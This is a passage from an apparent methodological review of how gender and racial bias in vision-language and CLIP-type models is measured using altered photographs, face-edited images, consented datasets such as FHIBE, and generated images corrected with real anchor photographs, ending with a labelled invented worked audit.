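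The researchers then changed the photographs to see whether the surroundings affected measured bias. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. They used these simple operations because a generative editor could have added its own stereotypes. When people checked strongly altered pictures, they still recognised the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time.

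Six generative VLMs answered 81 questions about each person's character, skills and suitable occupations, and the gap was the difference in "yes" answers. Five CLIP-type models retrieved pictures for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and MaxSkew measured how uneven the results were. Changes to objects and backgrounds had the largest effect on both measures, while changes in brightness had little effect.

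### How a small gap produces a 175% change

The paper reports the effect of each alteration as a relative change:

$$R=100\times\frac{|\text{gap before}-\text{gap after}|}{|\text{gap before}|}.$$

Weak background blur changed the gap by up to 175% in generative VLMs and 43% in CLIP-type models. Masking 10% of the objects changed it by up to 49% and 22%, respectively. These percentages are relative to the original gap, so the same change in percentage points produces a much larger percentage for a model that started with almost no gap. The next table shows four results for weak blur. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means more "yes" answers for men.

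| Model | Photographs | Gap before | Gap after | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | COCO-gender | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| Qwen2-VL | FACET | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 104% |
| Qwen2-VL | PHASE | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL | COCO-gender | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 9% |

For Qwen2-VL, blur changed the gap by more points on PHASE than on FACET, but the relative change was less than a third as large. The researchers excluded gaps below half a point because relative change becomes unstable when the gap is that small. On MIAP, for example, mPLUG-Owl3's gap went from 0.02 to −0.15 points, a relative change of about 850%.

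No alteration changed any model's gap by more than about 2.1 percentage points, and every gap of at least half a point kept its direction after every alteration. The gaps are small partly because each one is an average over all 81 questions, so a preference for men as labourers can cancel out a preference for women as teachers. The surroundings clearly affect the size of the gap, but the results don't show that they account for all of it. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* therefore goes too far in concluding that current tests measure reactions to the surroundings "rather than actual gender bias".

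Because the relative change has no sign, it also hides a pattern in the CLIP-type models. Masking 10% of the objects lowered MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of model and photo collection, while weak background blur raised it in all 20. The decrease would be expected if objects contribute to measured bias. The increase suggests that backgrounds were hiding some of that bias, perhaps because blurring them makes the person more prominent. A model may also react to the unnatural look of an altered picture, as some image scorers did in Xu's experiment.

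Masking objects also changed the models' rankings. Of the five models analyzed on FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap before masking and the second largest after. But its original gap of 0.65 points was nearly the same as those of two other models (0.68 and 0.72), so its first place meant little.

The researchers recommend reporting the average relative change next to each gap. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and an average change of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and an average change of 50%. But a 10% change would put the first model's gap between 0.045 and 0.055, and a 50% change would put the second's between 0.015 and 0.045, so the second model's gap would still be no larger than the first's. Reporting the change in percentage points would avoid this problem.

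### A gender-blind program that scores like CLIP

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, found an even clearer problem with COCO, the collection of captioned everyday photographs behind COCO-gender. Men were overrepresented in its pictures of sports, and women in its pictures of kitchens, bathrooms and parks. To see how this affects a bias test, they built a search program that couldn't associate anything with gender. The program compared only the words in captions, not the pictures, and software had already replaced terms such as "man" and "woman" with "person".

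They compared this program with CLIP and a random selection, using equal numbers of pictures of men and women. The table gives MaxSkew for the top 25 and top 100 results.

| Method | Top 25 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gender-blind word comparison | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The gender-blind program scores almost the same as CLIP because a search for skateboarding returns pictures of skateboarders, and most of the skateboarders in COCO are men. CLIP may still be biased, but this test can't distinguish it from a program that ignores gender, even with equal numbers of men and women.

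*Bias in the Picture* (2025) used 1,343 pairs of news images and questions and found that the visual context systematically shifted models' open-ended answers.

### Questions that don't ask about the picture

Cropping a photograph to the face removes most of the surroundings. Another option is to keep the photograph but ask about something else, as in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026). The user appears to attach a photo of themselves, then asks the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer an exam question. If the response depends on the user's apparent gender or race, the model is presumably relying on a stereotype.

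This approach also avoids refusals. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49% and 97% of the prompts sampled from four existing benchmarks, but it never refused the new tasks. However, Hirota and colleagues counted "unsure" as a refusal, and Fraser and Kiritchenko would regard many such answers as unbiased.

To check whether backgrounds still mattered, Hirota and colleagues gave one model, InternVL3-14B, face-only photographs from FairFace and full scenes from COCO. They compared the nouns, verbs and adjectives in its responses. The vocabulary differed much less between the two sets when the model wrote a story than when it described the picture.

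This result is partly expected, because a description should change with the scene. The comparison also measures word choice, not the difference between groups. A model could use similar vocabulary for face-only and full-scene photographs and still assign more nursing jobs to women when the scene is a kitchen. Measuring the gender gap separately on each set would test this directly.

In the main experiment, which used only FairFace, all 20 models responded differently to different groups. For example, stories featured mechanics more often for apparently male users and nurses more often for apparently female users. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender score for stories ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B. GPT-5 scored 14.5.

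These scores probably overstate the bias. The published formula scores every job that appears in the stories and averages the results. A job that appears in only one story scores 100, because all of its appearances are for one gender. Even an unbiased model would therefore score above zero. Shuffling the gender labels and recalculating the average would show what score to expect from an unbiased model.

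A low score on one task also did little to predict scores on the others. Correlations between the three tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, so a model that explains physics equally well to men and women may still write them very different stories.

### Photographs with an edited person

Editing real photographs is a compromise between the two approaches, because the scene comes from a camera but every group appears in it. Smith and colleagues selected COCO photographs of one person and cut out the rectangle around that person. The editing model InstructPix2Pix then drew a male and a female version of the rectangle, and the researchers put each one back into the photograph. Editing the whole photograph had produced worse pictures with invented details.

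Because some edits were still poor, Smith and colleagues automatically compared them with real pictures and discarded those that looked too different. Such a filter can remove images in which the editor deformed a person, but it may also remove images of people who look unusual for their gender. The edited rectangle includes the person's clothes and anything they are holding, so the editor can change those too. Smith and colleagues warn that combining several generative models may add up their biases and reduce gender to a stereotype.

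Chen and colleagues used a newer editor, Google's Nano Banana Pro, and changed only the face. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They made ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. The set, called FOCUS, has 480 pictures.

In the first of three tasks, the model had to choose between two versions of one photograph. The table shows how often the model chose the favoured group, averaged over all 45 pairings of the ten groups. With samples of this size, chance alone would give roughly 56%.

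| Model | Higher income | Better educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

When asked about income, the models rarely chose Black women and often chose white men. But the prompt told them to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that follows this instruction well will show a large gap between groups in how often it chooses them. The results show that the models can apply stereotypes to a face, but not that they would do so when asked for a fair decision.

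In the second task, which didn't include that instruction, the model estimated a person's salary bracket or level of education from one picture. GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen all estimated higher salaries for men on average, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, while Qwen favoured men. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, often chose the same option for everyone, so its small gaps are weak evidence of fairness.

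In the third and most realistic task, Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini recommended a salary for a job applicant based on a portrait and a short biography. The researchers combined every portrait with 50 biographies for the same occupation, producing 24,000 cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities persist even though only the face changes, but the evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. Race had a statistically significant effect on Llama's recommendations in all six occupations, on Gemini's in three and on GPT-5's in one. Gender had a significant effect in one occupation for Llama, two for Gemini and none for GPT-5.

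FOCUS also provides some evidence on how much ordinary photographs distort the measured gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a set of photographs in which clothes and settings vary. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from the overall pattern. For salary, the difference was 1.8 to 12 times as large on VisBias as on FOCUS for both genders and all five racial groups. For education, it was larger on VisBias for both genders but smaller for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

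In this comparison, ordinary photographs usually exaggerated the differences between groups but sometimes hid them. The two sets show different people, so the surroundings may not fully explain why their results differ. Chance also inflates the measure for groups with few pictures.

### What an editor can add

An editor that changes only the face leaves the background the same, but it can still draw a stereotyped face. If its Black women look older or less polished than its white women, the gap in how the tested model treats the two groups includes its reaction to those differences. This is plausible because Alvero and colleagues found that image generators draw some racial groups as much more attractive than others.

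Chen and colleagues found that the average change was more than six times as large inside the face region as outside it. GPT-4o, another VLM, recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a subset of the pictures. The edits are therefore recognisable, but an exaggerated racial stereotype would be recognisable too. The checks didn't cover apparent age or attractiveness, and the instructions let the editor change hairstyles and accessories where necessary.

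In 12.1% of the pictures, the facial expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, which could easily affect whom a model would rather approach. But when Chen and colleagues removed those pictures, the results for that question barely changed, and the old and new win rates correlated at 0.94.

All ten versions of each photograph went through the editor, so the test doesn't compare untouched faces with edited ones. But turning a white man into a Black woman requires a bigger change than turning him into another white man, and bigger changes may leave more visible traces. Starting with original photographs of people from every group would help balance this out.

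Chen and colleagues tried only one other editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, on 12 of the 48 photographs, and repeated only the second task. They compared the direction of the gaps within each occupation for three models.

| Model | Question | Same direction, gender | Same direction, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Education | 67% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | Salary | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini | Education | 50% | 75% |
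| Gemini | Salary | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen | Education | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen | Salary | 50% | 50% |

Random directions would agree about half the time, and five of the 12 results are exactly 50%. With only two photographs per occupation, much of the disagreement may be due to chance. Still, the check only weakly supports the paper's claim that the results are "qualitatively consistent across editors". It supports claims about overall patterns better than claims about a particular occupation.

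Mirroring each picture is a useful baseline because it doesn't change anything important about the person. It changed about 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers, but the differences between groups didn't change significantly. Because individual answers are quite unstable, a single pair of edited pictures is poor evidence of bias.

### A new face on the same body

When only the face is edited, the new person keeps the original body, clothes and posture, and perhaps hands with a different skin tone from the face. This mismatch may affect a model's output, which adds an error to the test. The model may also infer gender from the body and rely less on the face, which makes it look less biased than it is.

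Chen and colleagues tested whether mismatched bodies caused the gender gap by recalculating it on pictures in which the new face had the same gender as the original person. In their measure of estimated salary, the gap was 0.129 for all pictures, 0.112 for the matching ones and 0.148 for the rest. They conclude that mismatched bodies aren't the main cause.

However, all the men in the matching pictures come from photographs of men, and all the women from photographs of women. The two groups therefore no longer share the same clothes and scenes, which the edits were meant to keep constant. A better check would use photographs in which the body shows little about gender, such as one of a doctor in loose scrubs.

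Even a perfect face edit would leave out much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count as part of race or gender, as a cropped face does. Chen and colleagues accept a version of this limit and don't present their results as estimates for the general population. A small gap on FOCUS doesn't mean a model would treat real applicants equally, because they differ in more than their faces.

### Photographs taken with consent

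Edited photographs still raise the problem of consent, and researchers who use web collections often have to guess people's race and gender from the picture. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 27 collections used for fairness tests. Seven had been withdrawn by their creators, and only four mentioned consent.

Sony AI created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) as an alternative. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures where possible. Because these changes alter the dataset, researchers who compare results from different years need to record which version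 they used.

FHIBE covers very different parts of the world from the older collections. Three of those collections, FACET, COCO and MIAP, supplied photographs for the gender tests described above. Their regional shares are estimates.

| Region | FHIBE | FACET | COCO | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 49.8% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
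| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 48.3% | 42.8% |

A model's average result on FHIBE mostly reflects its performance on people in Africa and Asia, while its average on COCO mostly reflects its performance on people in North America and Europe, and neither dataset is a neutral sample of the world's population. Only 0.3% of FHIBE's pictures come from low-income economies, and none show anyone under 18.

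Collecting photographs this way costs much more than downloading them. Vendors had to pay participants and annotators at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Staff also checked every image by hand. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the collection was difficult and expensive to create.

The cost helps explain why even FHIBE has few pictures of many groups. Dividing people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine pictures per group. If a model's true accuracy for a group is 80%, an estimate from nine independent pictures has a margin of error of about plus or minus 26 percentage points. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the nine pictures could show only two people. A good generator could give a more accurate estimate for such a group, as CompDiff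 did for rare combinations of patient traits in the chest X-ray study.

Although FHIBE's participants gave consent, they chose their own pictures, so accompanying features such as clothing, lighting and cameras may still differ between regions. FHIBE records the camera, lighting, weather, scene and pose for each picture, so researchers can compare people photographed under similar conditions, although matching on each extra condition leaves fewer pictures. Xiang and colleagues used the collection to confirm known biases and also found that models performed worse for older people.

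The self-reported labels are best suited to questions about error rates, such as whether a face recogniser makes more errors for people of West African ancestry. Testing how a VLM responds to perceived race also requires labels for how people look to others, which may not match the ancestry they report.

The subjects of FHIBE's photographs are real people, but a generative model filled in parts of the background in some of them. These photographs originally showed bystanders who hadn't given consent, or details such as number plates and credit cards. Xiang and colleagues had the model paint over these details and bystanders, then checked the results by hand and tested whether the changes made the pictures less useful for evaluating models.

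## Checks to run before reporting a fairness estimate

The studies described so far suggest several checks. This section combines them in a proposed order, which nobody has tested as a complete procedure. It begins with decisions that cost nothing and leaves real photographs, usually the most expensive part, until near the end.

| Check | Errors it detects | Errors it misses | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
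| 1. State the attribute and the claim | A claim chosen to fit the results | A poorly defined attribute | Call the result exploratory and repeat the test on new images |
| 2. Verify the group shown | Wrong or unclear labels | Stereotyped pictures that every rater recognises | Redraw the rejected pictures |
| 3. Predict the group with the person masked | Settings and objects that differ between groups | Differences in clothing, age, expression or looks | Put every group in the same scenes |
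| 4. Compare variety within groups | Near-duplicates | Varied faces that share a stereotype | Vary the prompts and count people, not pictures |
| 5. Apply placebo edits | Reactions to any change, or to a known artifact | Artifacts that nobody thought to imitate | Claim only the effect that exceeds the placebo |
| 6. Repeat with an unrelated generator | Quirks of one generator | Stereotypes that both generators learned | Drop the claims on which they disagree |
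| 7. Run a real anchor set | Results that change on photographs | Errors in cases without photographs | Correct the estimate, or limit the claim to generated images |
| 8. List the situations not covered | Claims that go beyond the test | Situations that nobody listed | Narrow the claim |

### The claim and the labels

The written plan should name the groups, the question the model will be asked and the people the result should apply to. It should also say whether clothing and hair count as part of the attribute, and give the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Without a plan, a researcher can easily find a gap by chance. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs will look significant even if the model treats everyone alike. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) warns that using the same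 data to find groups and to evaluate them can overstate the evidence. Small groups are especially easy to discover by chance.

For the second check, at least three people who haven't seen the prompt should say which group each picture shows, with "can't tell" as an option. Automated judges are a weak substitute. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, two judges from different model families agreed on only 77% of images.

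The researcher should report rejections separately for each group. If raters reject 4% of the men's pictures and 20% of the women's, the average of 12% looks modest, but the remaining pictures of women may be the most stereotypical ones. The researcher should also run the tested model on the rejected pictures. If including them barely changes the measured gap between groups, the rejections have little effect on the result. The generator's refusals should also be reported by group, because if it often refuses to draw one group, the pictures it does produce of that group may show only the least sensitive scenes.

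### Differences between the groups' pictures

For the masking check, a rectangle should cover the whole person, because an outline would reveal hair and build. The researcher then trains a classifier to guess the group from what remains. All pictures from one prompt must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a kitchen it saw in training and appear better at guessing gender than it is.

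The tested model should also answer its usual question about the masked pictures. The classifier can find differences that don't affect the tested model's answers, so a classifier accuracy of 65% is harmless for this model if its gap on the masked pictures is zero. If the model still favours men by four points, roughly that much of the original gap may come from the surroundings. The figure is approximate because the model may respond differently to a kitchen when the person standing in it is visible. Covering only the face, hair and visible skin extends the check to clothing. Human ratings of the uncovered pictures are more useful for checking age, expression and attractiveness.

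To compare variety across groups, the researcher can measure how similar the generated people within each group look, preferably with software unrelated to the tested model. The researcher should also run that software on real photographs of the same groups, as Geradts did, to separate the software's bias from the generator's. The report should give the removal rate for near-duplicates in each group, and people should judge a sample of the removed pairs.

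### Placebo edits, other generators and real photographs

For the placebo edits, the researcher can redraw a person of the same group in the same scene, or imitate a known difference between the groups' pictures. For example, if the women's pictures are slightly brighter, the researcher can brighten the men's by the same amount and measure how much the answers change.

*Compared to What?* (2026) shows how much a placebo can change the conclusions of a text-based test. The study changed details such as a patient's gender or writing style, in 24 combinations of change, task and model. In 14 of them, the effect was larger than the model's normal variation between repeated answers, but only two of those 14 effects could be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. The placebo must also be about as large as the real edit, because a paraphrase that changes 20% of the words is an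 unfair comparison for an edit that changes 3%.

Disagreement between two generators is informative only if it exceeds the disagreement between two runs of one generator. *IMPLICIT-Bench* scored how far each prompt's pictures leaned towards a stereotype. Scores from two runs with different random starting points correlated at 0.62, while averages over three runs had a reliability of 0.83. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, reaching 0.90 would take about six runs. The second generator should come from another developer and, as far as anyone can tell, have been trained on different images.

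The real anchor set should use the same questions and similar scenes, and the comparison should cover each group separately. A small anchor set can give a misleading score. In the chest X-ray study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a classifier scored 0.878 for one group on 51 real images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.93. On a larger set of 211 images it scored 0.783, below that interval.

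The last check needs an estimate of how common the missing situations are. If the test covers a share 1 − u of real cases and finds a gap g there, and u is the same for both groups, the overall gap Δ must satisfy

$$(1-u)\,g-u\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ (1-u)\,g+u .$$

If the gap is five points among the covered cases and a fifth of all cases are missing, the overall gap could be anywhere from −16 to 24 points. If the researcher can defend assuming that the gap in the missing cases is at most 30 points in either direction, the range narrows to −2 to 10 points. That range still includes zero, so the test can establish the direction of the gap only for the covered cases.

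### How many images a test really contains

Images from one prompt tend to share a setting, a style and a kind of person, so the tested model often gives them similar answers. The formula for near-copies applies here too, with m as the number of images per prompt and ρ as the correlation between answers to images from the same prompt. For 20 prompts with 50 images each and a correlation of 0.2,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1000}{1+49\times0.2}\approx 93 .$$

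For a "yes" rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, not the 3 points that 1,000 independent images would give. Adding prompts reduces this margin, whereas adding images from the same prompts hardly changes it.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Effective images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
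| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 833 |

Researchers rarely know ρ precisely. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating the number of independent units as the main sample size when a result should apply to new units. In its example, 600 measurements in groups of 20, with a within-group correlation of 0.6, provide about as much information as 48 independent measurements. By the same reasoning, the first design in the table is closer to a study of 20 prompts than to one of 1,000 pictures.

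The effective number also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows of data are worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. In a fairness test, some prompts attract many "yes" answers for everyone. This makes the average "yes" rate uncertain, but if both groups appear in the same scenes, much of the variation cancels out of the gap. For n matched pairs, the variance of the gap is

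$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n},$$

where A and B are the answers for the two people in a pair. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves the equivalent result for simulations that share a random starting point. With 500 independent pairs, "yes" rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.6 within pairs, the margin of error falls from 6.2 to 3.9 points.

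A simple way to handle both kinds of dependence is to calculate the gap separately for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those gaps. If 20 prompts have gaps with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√20, or 2.7 points, and the margin of error is about 5.6 points. This requires no estimate of ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which also work when groups of related test items differ in size.

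For edited photographs, the independent unit is the original photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore resampled whole photographs, along with all their edited versions, to calculate confidence intervals. They also left out one photograph at a time to see whether any single photograph had a large effect on the results.

None of these methods accounts for the choice of generator, so the confidence interval reflects only how the estimate might change with more prompts to the same generator.

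A report that claims no gap exists also needs to state the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection, that gap is roughly 2.8 standard errors, or slightly more with few prompts. In the example with 20 prompts, it is about eight points. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, reports this minimum for each attribute.

### 3S Testing and the limits of extra data

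*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presented 3S Testing, an early attempt to test models on small groups with generated data. It was designed mainly for tables of records rather than images. The researchers trained a generator on the real test set, used it to produce many new records for a small group, and ran the tested model on those records. On five medical and financial datasets, they compared the resulting accuracy estimates with accuracy on a much larger real set. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and age, the average error was 11.9, compared with 20.3 when using the original test set.

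Researchers trained five or ten generators from different random starts and used the spread of the results to calculate uncertainty intervals. These intervals contained the true value more often than conventional ones and were also narrower. But the spread measures only the variation between training runs. If all the generators misrepresent a group in the same way, their results can agree closely and still be wrong.

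The generator learned only from the test set, and Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that it adds no new information. It still reduces random error by using patterns from the whole dataset to fill in details about the small group, provided those patterns also hold for that group. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) argues that generated data can't enlarge a sample for statistical inference.

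A generator that fills in one group's missing details from other groups can hide the problem a fairness test is meant to find. Suppose a diagnostic model misses a disease in older Black women because their symptoms differ, and the test set contains five such patients. If the generator gives them symptoms typical of other patients, the model will look more accurate for older Black women than it is. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real cases.

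A text-to-image generator learned from web images rather than from a sample of the people of interest, so its images are less direct evidence about those people. Combining them with a small set of photographs doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher averages results over 200 photographs and 1,800 generated images, nine-tenths of the generator's error remains. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that treating the two kinds of data as the same can produce bias and invalid conclusions.

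Sometimes a researcher has plenty of real images but few labels, such as thousands of skin photographs without a diagnosis. Generated images don't address this shortage of labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) instead combines a small set of labelled cases with many real unlabelled ones. It notes that an earlier method of this kind can give very precise but biased results when its assumptions are wrong.

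If no real data exist for a question, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes learning from earlier tasks that had both real and synthetic data. In a simple version, a researcher collects 19 earlier tests that measured the same kind of gap on generated and real images. If the two results never differed by more than eight points, a margin of eight points around the new generated result has a 95% chance of containing the real one. This holds only if the new test is the same kind of test as the earlier ones. The published comparisons cover tasks as different as melanoma detection and storytelling, so they probably can't be used to set this margin.

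### Correcting a generated estimate with real photographs

A small set of photographs can help correct a generated result as well as check it. Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions and corrects for errors in the predictions. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

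In a test of a vision model, the answer on a generated image can serve as a prediction of the answer on a photograph. Let $Y_i$ be the model's answer on photograph i, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let $F_i$ be its answer on a generated counterpart, made from a description of the same scene. The researcher has n such pairs and N further generated images, with answers $F'_j$. With a bar for an average, the corrected estimate is

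$$\hat\mu=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar F'-\bar F).$$

Both averages in the bracket come from generated images, so if the counterparts and the further images come from the same distribution, the generator's error affects both equally and cancels out on average. The bracket corrects for chance variation in which photographs were chosen. If the n scenes happen to get unusually many "yes" answers, their generated counterparts will tend to as well, and the bracket will lower the estimate.

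The number λ sets how much weight the bracket gets. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)+\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{N}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, also derive:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_F^2}.$$

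Substituting this weight into the variance leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where ρ is now the correlation between answers on photographs and answers on their counterparts. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the same formula for combining real and simulated tests of robots and self-driving cars.

Without generated images, the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With unlimited generated images, n photographs therefore give the same variance as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ photographs alone. For 200 photographs and a correlation of 0.7, this is 200/0.51, or about 392. The table gives the equivalent number of photographs for other correlations.

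| Correlation ρ | With 2,000 further generated images | With unlimited generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 361 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 759 | 1,053 |

Generated images with no link to particular photographs belong in the first row. Their answers are independent of the answers on the photographs, so the covariance is zero, the best weight is zero, and the estimate is simply the average on the photographs. A more intuitive correction gives the same result. A researcher might estimate the generator's error as $\bar F-\bar Y$ and subtract it from the generated average, but

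$$\bar F-(\bar F-\bar Y)=\bar Y .$$

Without a link between the generated and real images, the generated ones have no effect on the estimate, however many there are. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for generated text in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*. They create the link by having a language model write each new text from one real example. In their tests, this reduced the average squared error by more than half when few labelled texts were available.

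For image tests, the easiest way to meet the conditions is to write the list of scenes first. The researcher generates an image of every scene, then chooses some scenes at random and obtains real photographs of them. Random selection ensures that the scenes with photographs are like the others. If the researcher instead starts with whatever photographs are easy to find, the generator's error may differ between scenes with photographs and scenes without, and so not cancel.

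Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried a similar design on robots that pick up objects in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pairing 60 real trials with simulated ones. When the correlation was 0.72, adding up to 700 simulations saved more than 25% of the real trials. The formula predicts a saving of nearly half, but they used more cautious intervals and didn't adjust the weight λ. When the correlation was −0.05, simulations saved no real trials. Their additional simulated objects came from a different collection, so they had to assume the two sets were similar enough.

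It is unclear how high the correlation would be for fairness tests with generated people. Wang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.99, but these compare rankings of models. The correction needs agreement from one image to the next within a group. A model could rank the same on both kinds of image and still output "yes" for different people.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the correction can also make estimates from small samples less precise, because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few photographs. Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof that it never loses precision applies only to large samples. For normally distributed data, the correction improves precision only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of photographs. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 photographs but 0.35 for ten, so the correction is least reliable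 for rare groups, which need it most. Using the same photographs to choose λ and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the photographs and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the threshold for ten photographs to 0.58.

The variance formula can also help plan a study, the subject of *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Estimating a "yes" rate near 50% to within five points takes about 385 photographs. With a correlation of 0.7 and unlimited generated images, about 196 photographs would be enough. The same formulas apply to a fairness gap if $Y_i$ and $F_i$ each stand for the difference between the answers for a man and a woman in one scene.

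### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether model X is less likely to classify a woman than a man as suited to be a supervisor, and whether this gap is larger than model Y's. The company decides in advance that a gap of three points would matter and that work clothes don't count as part of gender. It draws 2,000 scene descriptions at random from records of its workplaces and generates one image of a man and one of a woman for each description.

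Three raters reject 4% of the men's pictures and 11% of the women's. Including the rejected pictures changes X's gap by only 0.3 points, so the labels pass. The masking check fails because, with the person hidden, a classifier still predicts their gender correctly in 64% of cases and X still favours men by four points. The company redraws the pictures with the man and the woman in front of the same background, and X's gap falls from 14 points to 10.

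The new pictures pass the next two checks. Near-duplicates make up 9% of the men's pictures and 11% of the women's. The women's pictures are slightly brighter, but brightening the men's to match changes X's "yes" rate by only 0.4 points. When the company redraws a scene with a different man, X changes its answer in 16% of cases, compared with 23% for a man and a woman. A different answer for a single pair is therefore weak evidence of bias. The average over 2,000 pairs has a margin of error of two points and is much stronger evidence.

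Both models favoured men with either generator, but which model had the larger gap depended on the generator. With the first generator, X's gap was 10 points and Y's was 7. With an unrelated generator, X's gap was 7 points and Y's was 9. Both differences between the models were larger than chance would explain.

For the anchor set, the company chooses 200 of the scenes at random and photographs a different man and woman in each, wearing the same clothes. X says "yes" only to the man in 26 scenes and only to the woman in 14, a gap of six points with a margin of error of 6.1. On the generated counterparts of those scenes, the gap is 11 points. On the other 1,800 scenes, it is 10. The correlation between real and generated results is 0.7, which gives a weight of about 0.6 and a corrected gap of

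$$6+0.6\times(10-11)=5.4\ \text{points}.$$

The corrected estimate's margin of error falls to 4.6 points, so its interval runs from 0.8 to 10.0 points. This narrowly excludes a gap of zero, which the photographs alone could not do. Y's gap on the photographs is 4 points, with a margin of error of 6.1 points.

Finally, the company lists what it didn't test. The scenes include no night shifts, no visibly disabled people and nobody over 65. The results apply only to the kinds of scene it tested.

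| Claim | On generated images | On photographs of the listed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A gap exists for X | Supported | Supported, but narrowly |
| X favours men | Supported by both generators | Supported, but narrowly |
| X has a larger gap than Y | Not supported, because the generators disagree | Not supported: the difference is 2 points, with a margin of 5.7 |
| X's gap has a given size | 10 points with one generator and 7 with the other | 5.4 points, with a range from 0.8 to 10.0 |
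| No gap exists | Contradicted for both models | Contradicted for X, undecided for Y |

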